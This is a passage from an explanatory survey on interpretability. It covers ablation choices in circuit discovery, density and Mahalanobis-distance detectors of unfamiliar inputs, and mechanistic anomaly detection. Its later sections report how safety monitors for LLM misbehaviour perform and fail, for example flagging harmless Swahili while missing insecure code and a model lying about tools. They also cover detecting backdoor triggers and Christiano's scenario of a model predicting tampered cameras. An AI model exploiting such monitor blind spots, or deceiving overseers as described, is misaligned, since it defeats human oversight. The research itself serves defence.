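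One component marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks over the characters up to the current one. To pick out the earlier characters, the head needs their positions, which it gets through a direct link from the input. The link also carries the characters themselves, but the head doesn't use them.

Zero ablation of this link deletes the positions. The head might then average over all five characters at every position, for instance, and output 2/5 throughout, so the link belongs to the circuit. Resampling could take the replacement from the text z, w, w, y, x. Its characters are different, but its positions also run from 1 to 5, so the head receives the same positions as before, the output doesn't change, and the link can be left out of the circuit.

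This difference had already led to a misleading result. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. Their own algorithm, ACDC, goes through the links one by one and drops each link whose ablation changes the output by less than a set amount. All three algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, but they were scored against the circuit required under zero ablation, so they seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead scored them against the circuit required under resampling and adapted two of them to work on links. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

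Whether the positional link belongs to the circuit depends on whether the task includes working out the positions. In GPT-2, too, what belongs to the circuit depends on how the task is defined. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that prediction is taken for granted and the question is how the model picks the right name.

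### Deleted information and false information

Some of the damage from an ablation may have little to do with what the removed component does. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it named the right sport about 33% of the time, the same as random guessing. When they resampled the entire model, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and carried information about that sport.

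In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, and it can take two forms. Suppose a head signals that "John" is the repeated name. If its activation is replaced with one from a prompt that repeats "Mary", later heads may suppress "Mary" and the model may answer "John", as it would for that other prompt. If the replacement comes from a prompt that repeats "Gary", it conflicts with the rest of the network, which still represents the names as John and Mary. This combination may never have occurred in training, and the later layers' output may be meaningless.

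The second form resembles the strangeness of a photograph with thousands of deleted pixels. Inside a network, it is nearly impossible to avoid, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely. Changing one neuron therefore nearly always creates a combination of values that no real input would produce. Li and Janson point out that this is harmless if the later layers respond the same way to the new value and the old one. Even an entirely normal value can be false information, as with the repeated "Mary".

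Training the network with random components switched off can make zero a neutral value, because the network learns to treat zero as "no information". However, this changes the model the researcher wanted to study. It also tends to spread each task over many components, which makes each one harder to interpret.

### The constant that does the least damage

To separate deletion from spoofing, Li and Janson ask how well the model could do on a task without a component's information. They call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the current input. Zero, mean and ordinary resample ablation are total, but counterfactual ablation is partial because its replacement comes from a near copy of the prompt, which still carries information about the original.

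Let X be a random prompt from the task, and let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the component's activation:

g(a) = E[loss between the model's prediction on X with a in place and its normal prediction on X].

Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g, and no total ablation does less damage. Any total ablation chooses its replacement A, fixed or random, independently of X, so its average loss is the average of g(A) over the possible values of A. That average can't be below g(a*), because no value of g is. In the example with the squares, a* is 5 and g(5) is 576, while resampling averages g(1) and g(7), which are both 1,152.

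The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on X. As in the same example, the damage can be zero even though the component matters, if the paired prompt happens to produce the same activation.

No formula gives a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant step by step, much as training adjusts weights. They applied this to each attention head and each larger block in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The gap is the average loss an ablation causes.

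| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Compared with optimal ablation, zero ablation made the median component look about nine times as important, mean ablation three times, and resampling between five and six times. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, since the optimal constant does less damage without providing any more information about the prompt. The correlations show that the choice of ablation also changes which components rank as most important. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation for comparison because it keeps most of the prompt consistent, and they consider it the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs of prompts exist. For many kinds of text,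 though, it is unclear what near copy of the prompt to use.

The differences also appear in whole circuits. With 1,000 links kept and the rest ablated, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. A small part of GPT-2 can therefore account for more of its behaviour on this task than earlier tests suggested.

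Li and Janson also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand with circuits from an automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit. Under the other ablations, the search found circuits that were smaller than the manual one and had a loss 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson see this as evidence for optimal ablation, because careful study should have identified the important components. The argument is suggestive at best, since it assumes that the manual circuit is nearly right, and Wang and colleagues used other ablations to find and test it.

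### Where a fact is stored

The replacement can also change where in a network a fact seems to be stored. Kevin Meng and colleagues took prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model became less likely to answer "Paris". They then restored the original activations of a few layers at a time. If this brought back much of the lost probability, those layers seemed to matter for the fact.

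Li and Janson repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, with an optimal constant in place of the noise. The model normally gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%, which fell to 12.3% with the noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant hid the subject completely, while the noise left some information about it.

They then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last word of the prompt. With the constant, the best group, layers 30 to 34, recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The fact therefore seemed to be concentrated in fewer layers when they used the constant. It is unclear whether this more localized result would help anyone edit the fact.

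### Integrated gradients inside the network

Ablating every component separately is slow because each one requires another run of the model. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have 234 to 1,188 attention heads and larger blocks, and about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons. An anomaly detector that needed ablation effects for each new input would have to repeat these runs every time. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients.

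Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, adapts the method that assigns credit to pixels. It needs a normal prompt and an altered prompt with a different answer. A component's score is the product of two quantities:

score = (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the normal prompt) × average slope.

The slope measures how fast the log-probability of the right answer changes with the component's activation. The program averages the slope over several points, five in this study, on a straight line between the two prompts' token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent their words). Averaging guards against saturation, as it does with pixels. The altered prompt is the baseline, so the score estimates the effect of a counterfactual ablation. The scores need not add up to the total difference between the prompts, because the line runs between the embeddings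 rather than between the component's own activations.

Integrated gradients can also run from one hidden layer to the next, to measure how strongly a feature in the first affects a feature in the second. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for this use. Hidden layers have no natural axes, so the post adds a requirement to the usual axioms. If one rotates the axes until the activation lies along a single axis, that axis should get all the credit. According to the post, only the straight path meets this requirement along with the others. But the direction of an activation depends on the point it is measured from, so one has to choose the baseline before applying the requirement.

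Apollo Research considers zero and the average over a dataset as baselines, and finds a problem with each. In the example with the squares, the first layer's activation is 1 or 7, with an average of 4, and the next layer squares it. When the activation is 7, the next layer's value is 49, and integrated gradients from the baseline of 4 explains 49 − 16 = 33. But the next layer's own average is 25, which leaves only 49 − 25 = 24 to explain from that baseline, so the credit doesn't add up from layer to layer. A baseline of zero works for squares, since the square of 0 is 0, but it fails for functions such as the sigmoid, a common S-shaped function that turns 0 into 0.5.

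The post says its authors have no principled way to choose a baseline. One commenter objected to the method itself, arguing that the slope near the baseline is of no interest and that there is no good reason to want credit to add up. The reply was that attributions need some fixed total to be comparable. That supports wanting completeness but doesn't help choose a baseline.

### A finding that survived mean ablation

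Two papers from 2026 repeated some of their own tests with other ablations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. Its main experiments used zero ablation and measured two properties:

- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's circuit instead of a random set of the same size and composition, divided by the model's normal accuracy.
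- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks.

The researchers then repeated both measurements with mean ablation, averaging over altered prompts for the task being tested. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which computes the slopes differently from EAP-IG.

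| Circuit made of | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The conclusions held. Circuits made of heads and blocks mattered for their tasks, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks. The largest change was in two Llama models, where the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

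The check is limited because the researchers changed the ablation in the test but kept the same circuits, which they had found by comparing normal prompts with altered ones. They also tried only the mean as an alternative, so the results don't show what effect resampling or optimal ablation would have. Still, changing the replacement shifted the gap by only a few points, which is small compared with a gap of around 30.

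### An advantage that depended on resampling

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for a much smaller effect, a difference between the circuits a model uses for common and rare words. In their task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should predict D by copying. They made four versions, each with words from a different frequency band, and a fifth with a natural mixture. They then used ACDC with resampling to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

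Some links, which the researchers call the universal core, appeared in the circuits for all five versions, while others appeared in only one. If the links found in only one circuit were specialized for their own frequency band, adding them to the core should raise accuracy most on that band. To test this, the researchers measured how much these links raised accuracy on their own band and subtracted the average rise on the other versions. The table gives this same-band advantage in percentage points.

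| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1b | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling (p ≤ 0.028). It practically disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation (p ≥ 0.093). Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from resampling and is not evidence of specialised circuits.

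The table supports that conclusion less well than the significance tests suggest. In the three largest models, zero ablation reduced the circuits' accuracy to below about half a percent, which is too low for much of an advantage to show. The clearest evidence is from Pythia-160m, where the extra links raised accuracy by 12.7 points both on their own band and on the others. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was two to four times as large as under resampling, but it failed the significance test because the results also varied more. When the researchers added a fifth band of very rare words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three repetitions for every model.

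Bayat Makou and colleagues explain the problem themselves for a second task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". One model had a significant advantage of 1.9 points under resampling and only 0.2 points under zero ablation, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two advantages (p = 0.22). They warn that a result can be significant under one ablation and not under another even if the effect doesn't really differ between them, a warning that also applies to the copying task.

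Their broader claim, that links found for one band are useful for all of them, is better supported. Accuracy on the other versions rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself under resampling, and 66% to 96% as much under mean ablation.

X-Proportion suggests why zero ablation was so destructive. ACDC had searched with resampling, so it could drop any link that carried only information shared by all the prompts, such as positions. Zero ablation then deletes that shared information as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues blame the unfamiliar activations produced by setting most of the links to zero, and both causes may have contributed. Either way, ACDC had not selected the circuits to withstand zero ablation.

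### Whether one ablation is right

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, because the ablation partly defines the task. Li and Janson argue that, among total ablations, the question of how well the model could do without a component has a unique answer. They acknowledge that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is the correct one.

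The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof about optimal ablation takes the choice of prompts as given. If all the prompts are like the one about John and Mary, the best constant can keep the signal that a name comes next, but it can't if it also has to work for recipes and computer code. X-Proportion raises a similar question about positions. The link can be left out if each position can have its own constant, because the constants can then convey the positions, but it is needed if one constant has to serve every position. Researchers therefore still have to decide what belongs to the task. Once they have, optimal ablation removes much of the damage caused by false information.

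The smallest loss may also not be the most accurate measure of what a component normally does. Li and Janson note that a well-chosen constant might activate a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But language models do seem to have spare mechanisms. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when others are ablated. In Pythia-1.4b, three searches on the same frequency band found circuits that worked about equally well but had only 21% to 27% of their links in common. If a constant activates a spare mechanism, the component will look less important than it is in normal use.

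Some questions require false information. A researcher can test whether an activation carries the answer by replacing it with the activation from another prompt and checking whether the output changes to that prompt's answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with their frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, even when that activation came from a different band. Replacing the activation with zero or the best constant could not have shown this, because neither contains another prompt's answer.

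## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from activations: distance from which data

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike a model's training data, since the model's output for them may be unreliable. Ablation changes the activations, whereas a detector only measures how far they lie from the reference. Before applying this idea to activations, researchers tried it on the inputs themselves. They fitted a generative model that gives every possible input a likelihood (here, a probability density) and planned to flag inputs with low likelihood.

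### House numbers that seemed more normal than the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then compared the model's likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 photographs with those for pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

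The new photographs averaged 3.464 bits per value and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house number therefore had a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST), and averaging five Glow models barely changed the result. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

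A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. Its log-likelihood for a value x is then a constant minus x²/8. The average of x² is 4 in the training data, so the x²/8 term lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 on average. For data with the same mean but a variance of 1, the average reduction is only 0.125, so the model assigns that data a higher average log-likelihood than its training data.

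Nalisnick and colleagues derived a general version of this argument for a restricted form of Glow. If two collections have the same mean, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is roughly half the curvature of the log-likelihood times the difference in their variances. The curvature is negative, so the collection with less variance has the higher average log-likelihood. The house numbers (SVHN) have roughly the same mean as the photographs (CIFAR-10) and less variance in all three colour channels, which the researchers describe by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The derivation is only approximate, but other experiments agreed with it. Fading the images towards grey raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits.

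### Dividing by the likelihood under a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar problem in a model trained on the clothing pictures. An image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Digit images have a lot of black space, which is easy to predict, and this raised their likelihood more than the unfamiliar shapes lowered it.

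Their remedy uses a second model with the same design, trained on damaged copies of the same pictures. In each copy, every pixel has a fixed chance, such as 10% or 30%, of changing to a random value. The damage spoils the shape of a shoe but leaves much of the general pattern of light and dark. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p is the likelihood under the original model and p₀ the likelihood under the background model. A low score marks an image as unfamiliar. Suppose a picture of a shoe has log-likelihoods of −2,000 and −2,300 under the two models, and a digit has −1,300 and −1,310. The digit has the higher likelihood, but its score is only 10, compared with 300 for the shoe.

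The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar data, using the better of two versions of the background model in each case.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| DNA of 10 known classes of bacteria | DNA of 60 classes discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

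An AUROC of 0.095 means that in about nine out of ten pairs, the house number scored as more normal than the photograph. The DNA model had a problem similar to the black-pixel one, because its likelihoods depended heavily on how many letters in a sequence were G or C.

The result also depends on how the background model is made. Ren and colleagues tried nine combinations of the amount of damage and the strength of a penalty on large weights. When the unfamiliar images were printed letters, the AUROC ranged from 0.358 to 0.798. They used these letters to choose the settings for the test on digits, so the method relied partly on examples of unfamiliar images.

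They also tried choosing the settings using lightly damaged clothing pictures instead of real unfamiliar images. These settings still scored 0.958 on the digits but only 0.414 on the letters, which is worse than chance. A background that helps detect one kind of unfamiliar image can therefore fail on another.

For language models, a background model to compare against is often already available. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) divides a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model by its likelihood under the original pretrained model, which requires no extra training.

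### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Better generative models may not make the background unnecessary. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 got worse at detecting pictures of traffic signs as training went on, with its AUROC falling from 0.631 after 50 passes through the data to 0.550 at the end. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model with no errors would not solve the problem, because the density of a case depends on the coordinates used to describe it.

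Suppose a warehouse stocks cubic boxes with sides of up to 1 metre, and the density of boxes with side x is 2x, so large boxes are more common. Someone could also describe each box by its floor area, x², or its volume, x³. If z = f(x) is the new description, the density changes to

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

because values that f spreads apart become less dense and values that it squeezes together become denser. For a small box and a large one, this gives:

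| Box | Density by side | Density by floor area | Density by volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side of 0.1 m | 0.2 | 1 | 6.67 |
| Side of 0.9 m | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

The small box is unusual if the warehouse records side lengths, the large box is unusual if it records volumes, and all boxes are equally normal if it records floor areas. The stock is the same in all three cases, and every density is exact.

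Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is nearly unlimited. For any continuous distribution with positive density on a convex region, one change of coordinates makes the density uniform, and another gives the points almost any densities one chooses. Even if the data must follow a standard Gaussian distribution in the new coordinates, in two or more dimensions one can still swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a similar example in which a change of coordinates makes a search for low-density points fail.

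People rarely choose coordinates with a detector in mind. Camera makers, for example, adjust how sensors record colour for other reasons. Le Lan and Dinh give an example with coloured pixels. Nearly all of them are shades of black, a few are white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels are all almost the same colour, so they are packed into a tiny region and have the same density as the black ones. A density detector flags only the grey pixels, while a person would point to the white ones. The grey pixels are rare, so the detector isn't simply wrong, but its criterion for what is unusual differs from the person's.

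A ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels. Suppose we compare the warehouse's stock with that of a second warehouse, where all side lengths are equally common. The ratios for the small and large box are 0.2 and 1.8, whether the staff record sides, areas or volumes. If all volumes are equally common in the second warehouse instead, the ratios are 6.67 and 0.74, again in any coordinates.

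These are the same numbers as in the table. Using the plain density by volume amounts to comparing the boxes with a flat background, set by the coordinates, in which all volumes are equally common. The ratio lets people choose the background explicitly, but as Le Lan and Dinh point out, this choice amounts to a guess about how the anomalies are distributed.

The argument about coordinates applies to a language model's activations, which are continuous, but it doesn't carry over directly to text, which consists of discrete tokens with ordinary probabilities.

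### The Mahalanobis distance

Detectors that use activations often start by fitting a bell curve in many dimensions, called a Gaussian, to the activations on familiar inputs. If the units vary independently, the density at a list of activations a₁, a₂ and so on is proportional to

exp(−½ [(a₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (a₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + …]),

where each μ is a mean and each σ² a variance. The sum in square brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The larger it is, the lower the density. For independent units, its square root is the simple anomaly score s, which counts standard deviations from the mean.

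Suppose two uncorrelated units have means of 0 and variances of 100 and 1. The point (10, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of √(100/100) = 1 from the mean, and the point (0, 3) has a distance of √(9/1) = 3. The second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance but three times as far in Mahalanobis distance, because the second unit rarely varies that much. If more varied reference texts raise the second unit's variance to 9, the Mahalanobis distance of (0, 3) falls to √(9/9) = 1, the same as that of (10, 0), even though the input and the model haven't changed.

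Real units are usually correlated, so the full method first turns the axes to directions in which the data vary independently. It then divides the squared distance along each direction by the variance in that direction. In matrix form, the result is

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of all the variances and correlations. Take two units with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) would both get 2.83 if one ignored the correlation. With it, their distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because the two units nearly always move together and (2, −2) breaks the pattern.

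Shifting, stretching or rotating the axes doesn't affect this distance, provided one refits the mean and the covariance. Nonlinear transformations do affect it, and a network applies them repeatedly across its layers. So, as in Le Lan and Dinh's argument, the result depends on the representation, which here means the layer one uses.

### Subtracting the distance from a background

The plain distance sums contributions from every direction, including many that are unrelated to whether an input is familiar. Suppose one direction adds 8 to the squared distance of unfamiliar inputs, and another 600 directions behave the same way for all inputs. Those 600 directions add about 600 on average, but their total varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 35, which makes the increase of 8 hard to detect.

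Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, cancel the uninformative directions by subtracting a second distance:

relative distance = d²(familiar class) − d².

The method fits one Gaussian to each class in the training data, with a shared covariance, and a background Gaussian to all the classes together. The relative distance to a class is the squared Mahalanobis distance to that class's Gaussian minus the squared distance to the background Gaussian, and the score is the smallest relative distance to any class. In a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so the two distances nearly cancel. The relative distance is a log-likelihood ratio for activations, up to a constant and a factor of two.

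The researchers tested it on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the familiar ones, such as photographs from another collection of everyday objects. The table shows the AUROC for networks before and after fine-tuning on the familiar classes.

| Task | Fine-tuned? | Plain distance | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10) | No | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10) | Yes | 0.944 | 0.931 |
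| Requests to a digital assistant | No | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | Yes | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Bacterial DNA | No | 0.485 | 0.604 |
| Bacterial DNA | Yes | 0.559 | 0.720 |

Subtracting the background helped a lot before fine-tuning, but afterwards only on the DNA data. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves less for the subtraction to cancel. In a DNA network trained from scratch, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.662 early in training and fell to 0.531 by the end, even though the network's accuracy on new sequences improved. The relative distance's AUROC rose with the accuracy and then levelled off.

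Methods can adjust activations by rescaling as well as by subtraction. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a variant by Müller and Hein that rescales every activation vector to the same length, which makes the data fit the Gaussian assumption better.

### Web text as the background

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used a broad collection of web text as the background, because summaries and translations have no classes. Its summarisation model, trained on BBC articles, sometimes produced only the sentence "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN. The model's uncertainty about its summaries was worse than chance at detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with an AUROC of 0.424. The plain distance of the input's activations from those of BBC articles reached 0.651, and the relative distance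 reached 0.828. For chat transcripts, which are very different from news, the plain distance reached 0.995.

A translation model gave similar results for most kinds of text. For sentences about computing, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.959. For legal sentences, it lowered the AUROC from 0.511 to 0.389, which means they tended to score as more familiar than new sentences from the training domain. This may be partly because the legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did. Treating such texts as familiar might even be right if the aim is to find sentences the model will translate badly, but it is a failure if the aim is to tell whether a text comes from the training domain.

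Ren and colleagues replaced the background for the translation model with sentences from a different web collection, and the results barely changed. They conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to the choice of background. But they only swapped one broad web collection for another, and a background of legal texts might have given a different result.

### Harmful requests as unfamiliar requests

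Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, experimented with using distance to reject unusual requests to a language model. They fitted a Gaussian to the activations on ordinary requests for help and tested whether harmful requests lay further from it. They fitted the detector without harmful examples, so in principle it could also catch other kinds of strange or off-topic requests.

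The data had no classes to compare, so they made the background from the ordinary requests themselves by ignoring the correlations:

score = d²(with correlations) − d²(without correlations).

The score measures how far a request breaks the usual relations between units, so the subtraction can hide an extreme input whose activations follow the usual pattern. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, −2) scores 80 − 8 = 72, while (2, 2) scores about 4 − 8 = −4. The point (10, 10) scores about 105 − 200 = −95. Familiar cases average 0, so this point would look exceptionally normal, although both units are ten standard deviations from their means.

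The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Giving the detector 10 examples of harmful requests raised it to 0.94. With the same number of examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model without any. But with examples, the detector partly measures resemblance to known harmful requests, so its higher score is weaker evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of harm.

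### Nearly every Swahili conversation

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether distance can catch kinds of misbehaviour absent from a safety classifier's training data. They trained a classifier, called a guard model, on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of misbehaviour, including extreme flattery, hidden use of tools and insecure computer code. They then added a multiple of an anomaly score to the guard model's score and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of safe conversations like those in the training data.

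They also translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, to see how the monitors treated something unfamiliar but safe. These are the results for monitors built on the language model Gemma 2 9B:

| Monitor | Misbehaviour caught (average of seven kinds) | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
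| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili conversations in the reference data | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the text. The Mahalanobis distance caught slightly more misbehaviour than perplexity did, but the false-positive rate was 1% on familiar conversations and 98.4% on Swahili ones. A company that knew only the first figure would greatly underestimate the false positives among Swahili-speaking users.

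Twenty conversations can make such a difference because the detector divides the distance in each direction by the standard deviation of the reference data. Suppose the familiar conversations have a variance of only 0.01 in some direction, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, and the Swahili ones lie 10 away from the mean. Their distance is 10/0.1 = 100. If one in every 1,000 reference conversations is in Swahili, the variance rises to about 0.11 and the distance falls to about 30. The detector is then less sensitive to everything in that direction, harmful or not.

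Feng and colleagues see the result as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the cases are harmless. The average share of misbehaviour caught stayed the same, but the benchmark has no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't test whether the 20 additions made those harder to catch. The remaining rate of 7.6% is still well above the 1% target, and someone has to notice each new kind of harmless input before adding it.

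The detector's measure of unfamiliarity also had little to do with harm. With the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of the answers with insecure code and 2.7% of the cases in which an assistant lied about a missing or failed tool. It did better on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, where the share caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7%.

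### Which activations, and which familiar texts

Feng and colleagues also varied the activations while keeping the seven kinds of misbehaviour the same. They used activations from either the original language model or the guard model, and took the average over all tokens, the maximum, or only the last token. Five of the six combinations caught between 39.3% and 40.6% of the misbehaviour, hardly more than the guard model alone. The sixth, the last token of the guard model, caught 44.8%. The comparison used the same test sets as the main results, so if the activations were chosen based on it, the 44.8% may be somewhat too high.

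The best layer differs between models as well. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* found that signs of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, were clearest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. Its method combines the distances from all layers so that nobody has to choose a layer in advance. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) also computes a separate reference for each layer, but uses a direction instead of a distance. It finds the direction in which activations on safe prompts vary most and measures how far a new prompt's activation points away from it.

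The kind of text in the reference data affects detection even when all of it is ordinary English. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) fitted Gaussians to a language model's activations on 1,000 sentences at a time and used them to detect ungrammatical sentences. The detector did worse when those 1,000 sentences came from academic writing or transcribed speech.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) contrasts with the Swahili result. Its detector also learns only from safe English text, yet it reportedly works in more than 14 other languages and has up to 40 times fewer false positives. It measures distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that separate encoder models produce for whole texts. If an encoder gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, a Swahili conversation would look familiar even to a detector trained only on English. That could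 explain why the results differ, but testing it directly would require running both detectors on the same conversations.

A threshold can also fail on inputs in the same language as the data used to set it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tested a simple backdoor detector that measures how much fine-tuning has changed a model's activations on a prompt. The researchers set the threshold just above the 98th percentile for 5,000 prompts from real chats, so about 2% of ordinary prompts should exceed it. The false-positive rate was much higher on harmful requests without the trigger, and some scored higher than requests with the trigger. Safety training had also changed the model's response to harmful requests, and the detector couldn't distinguish that change from a backdoor.

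## Mechanistic anomaly detection: which examples count as normal

A distance-based detector flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation because the activations were unfamiliar. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks only for cases in which a model produces its output for an unusual reason, whether or not the input looks unusual. It uses a set of trusted examples as its reference, and whoever chooses them also decides which reasons count as normal.

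### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The predicted picture looks the same in each case, so checking the output isn't enough to tell which reason applies. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model represents about the world when its outputs don't reveal it.

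Christiano proposes starting with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. A program then looks for an explanation of why the model so often predicts this picture, in terms of the model's weights and inputs. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that the atoms in a diamond keep the same arrangement, so they reflect light in the same way from one moment to the next. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, the program checks whether this explanation still applies and flags the case if it doesn't.

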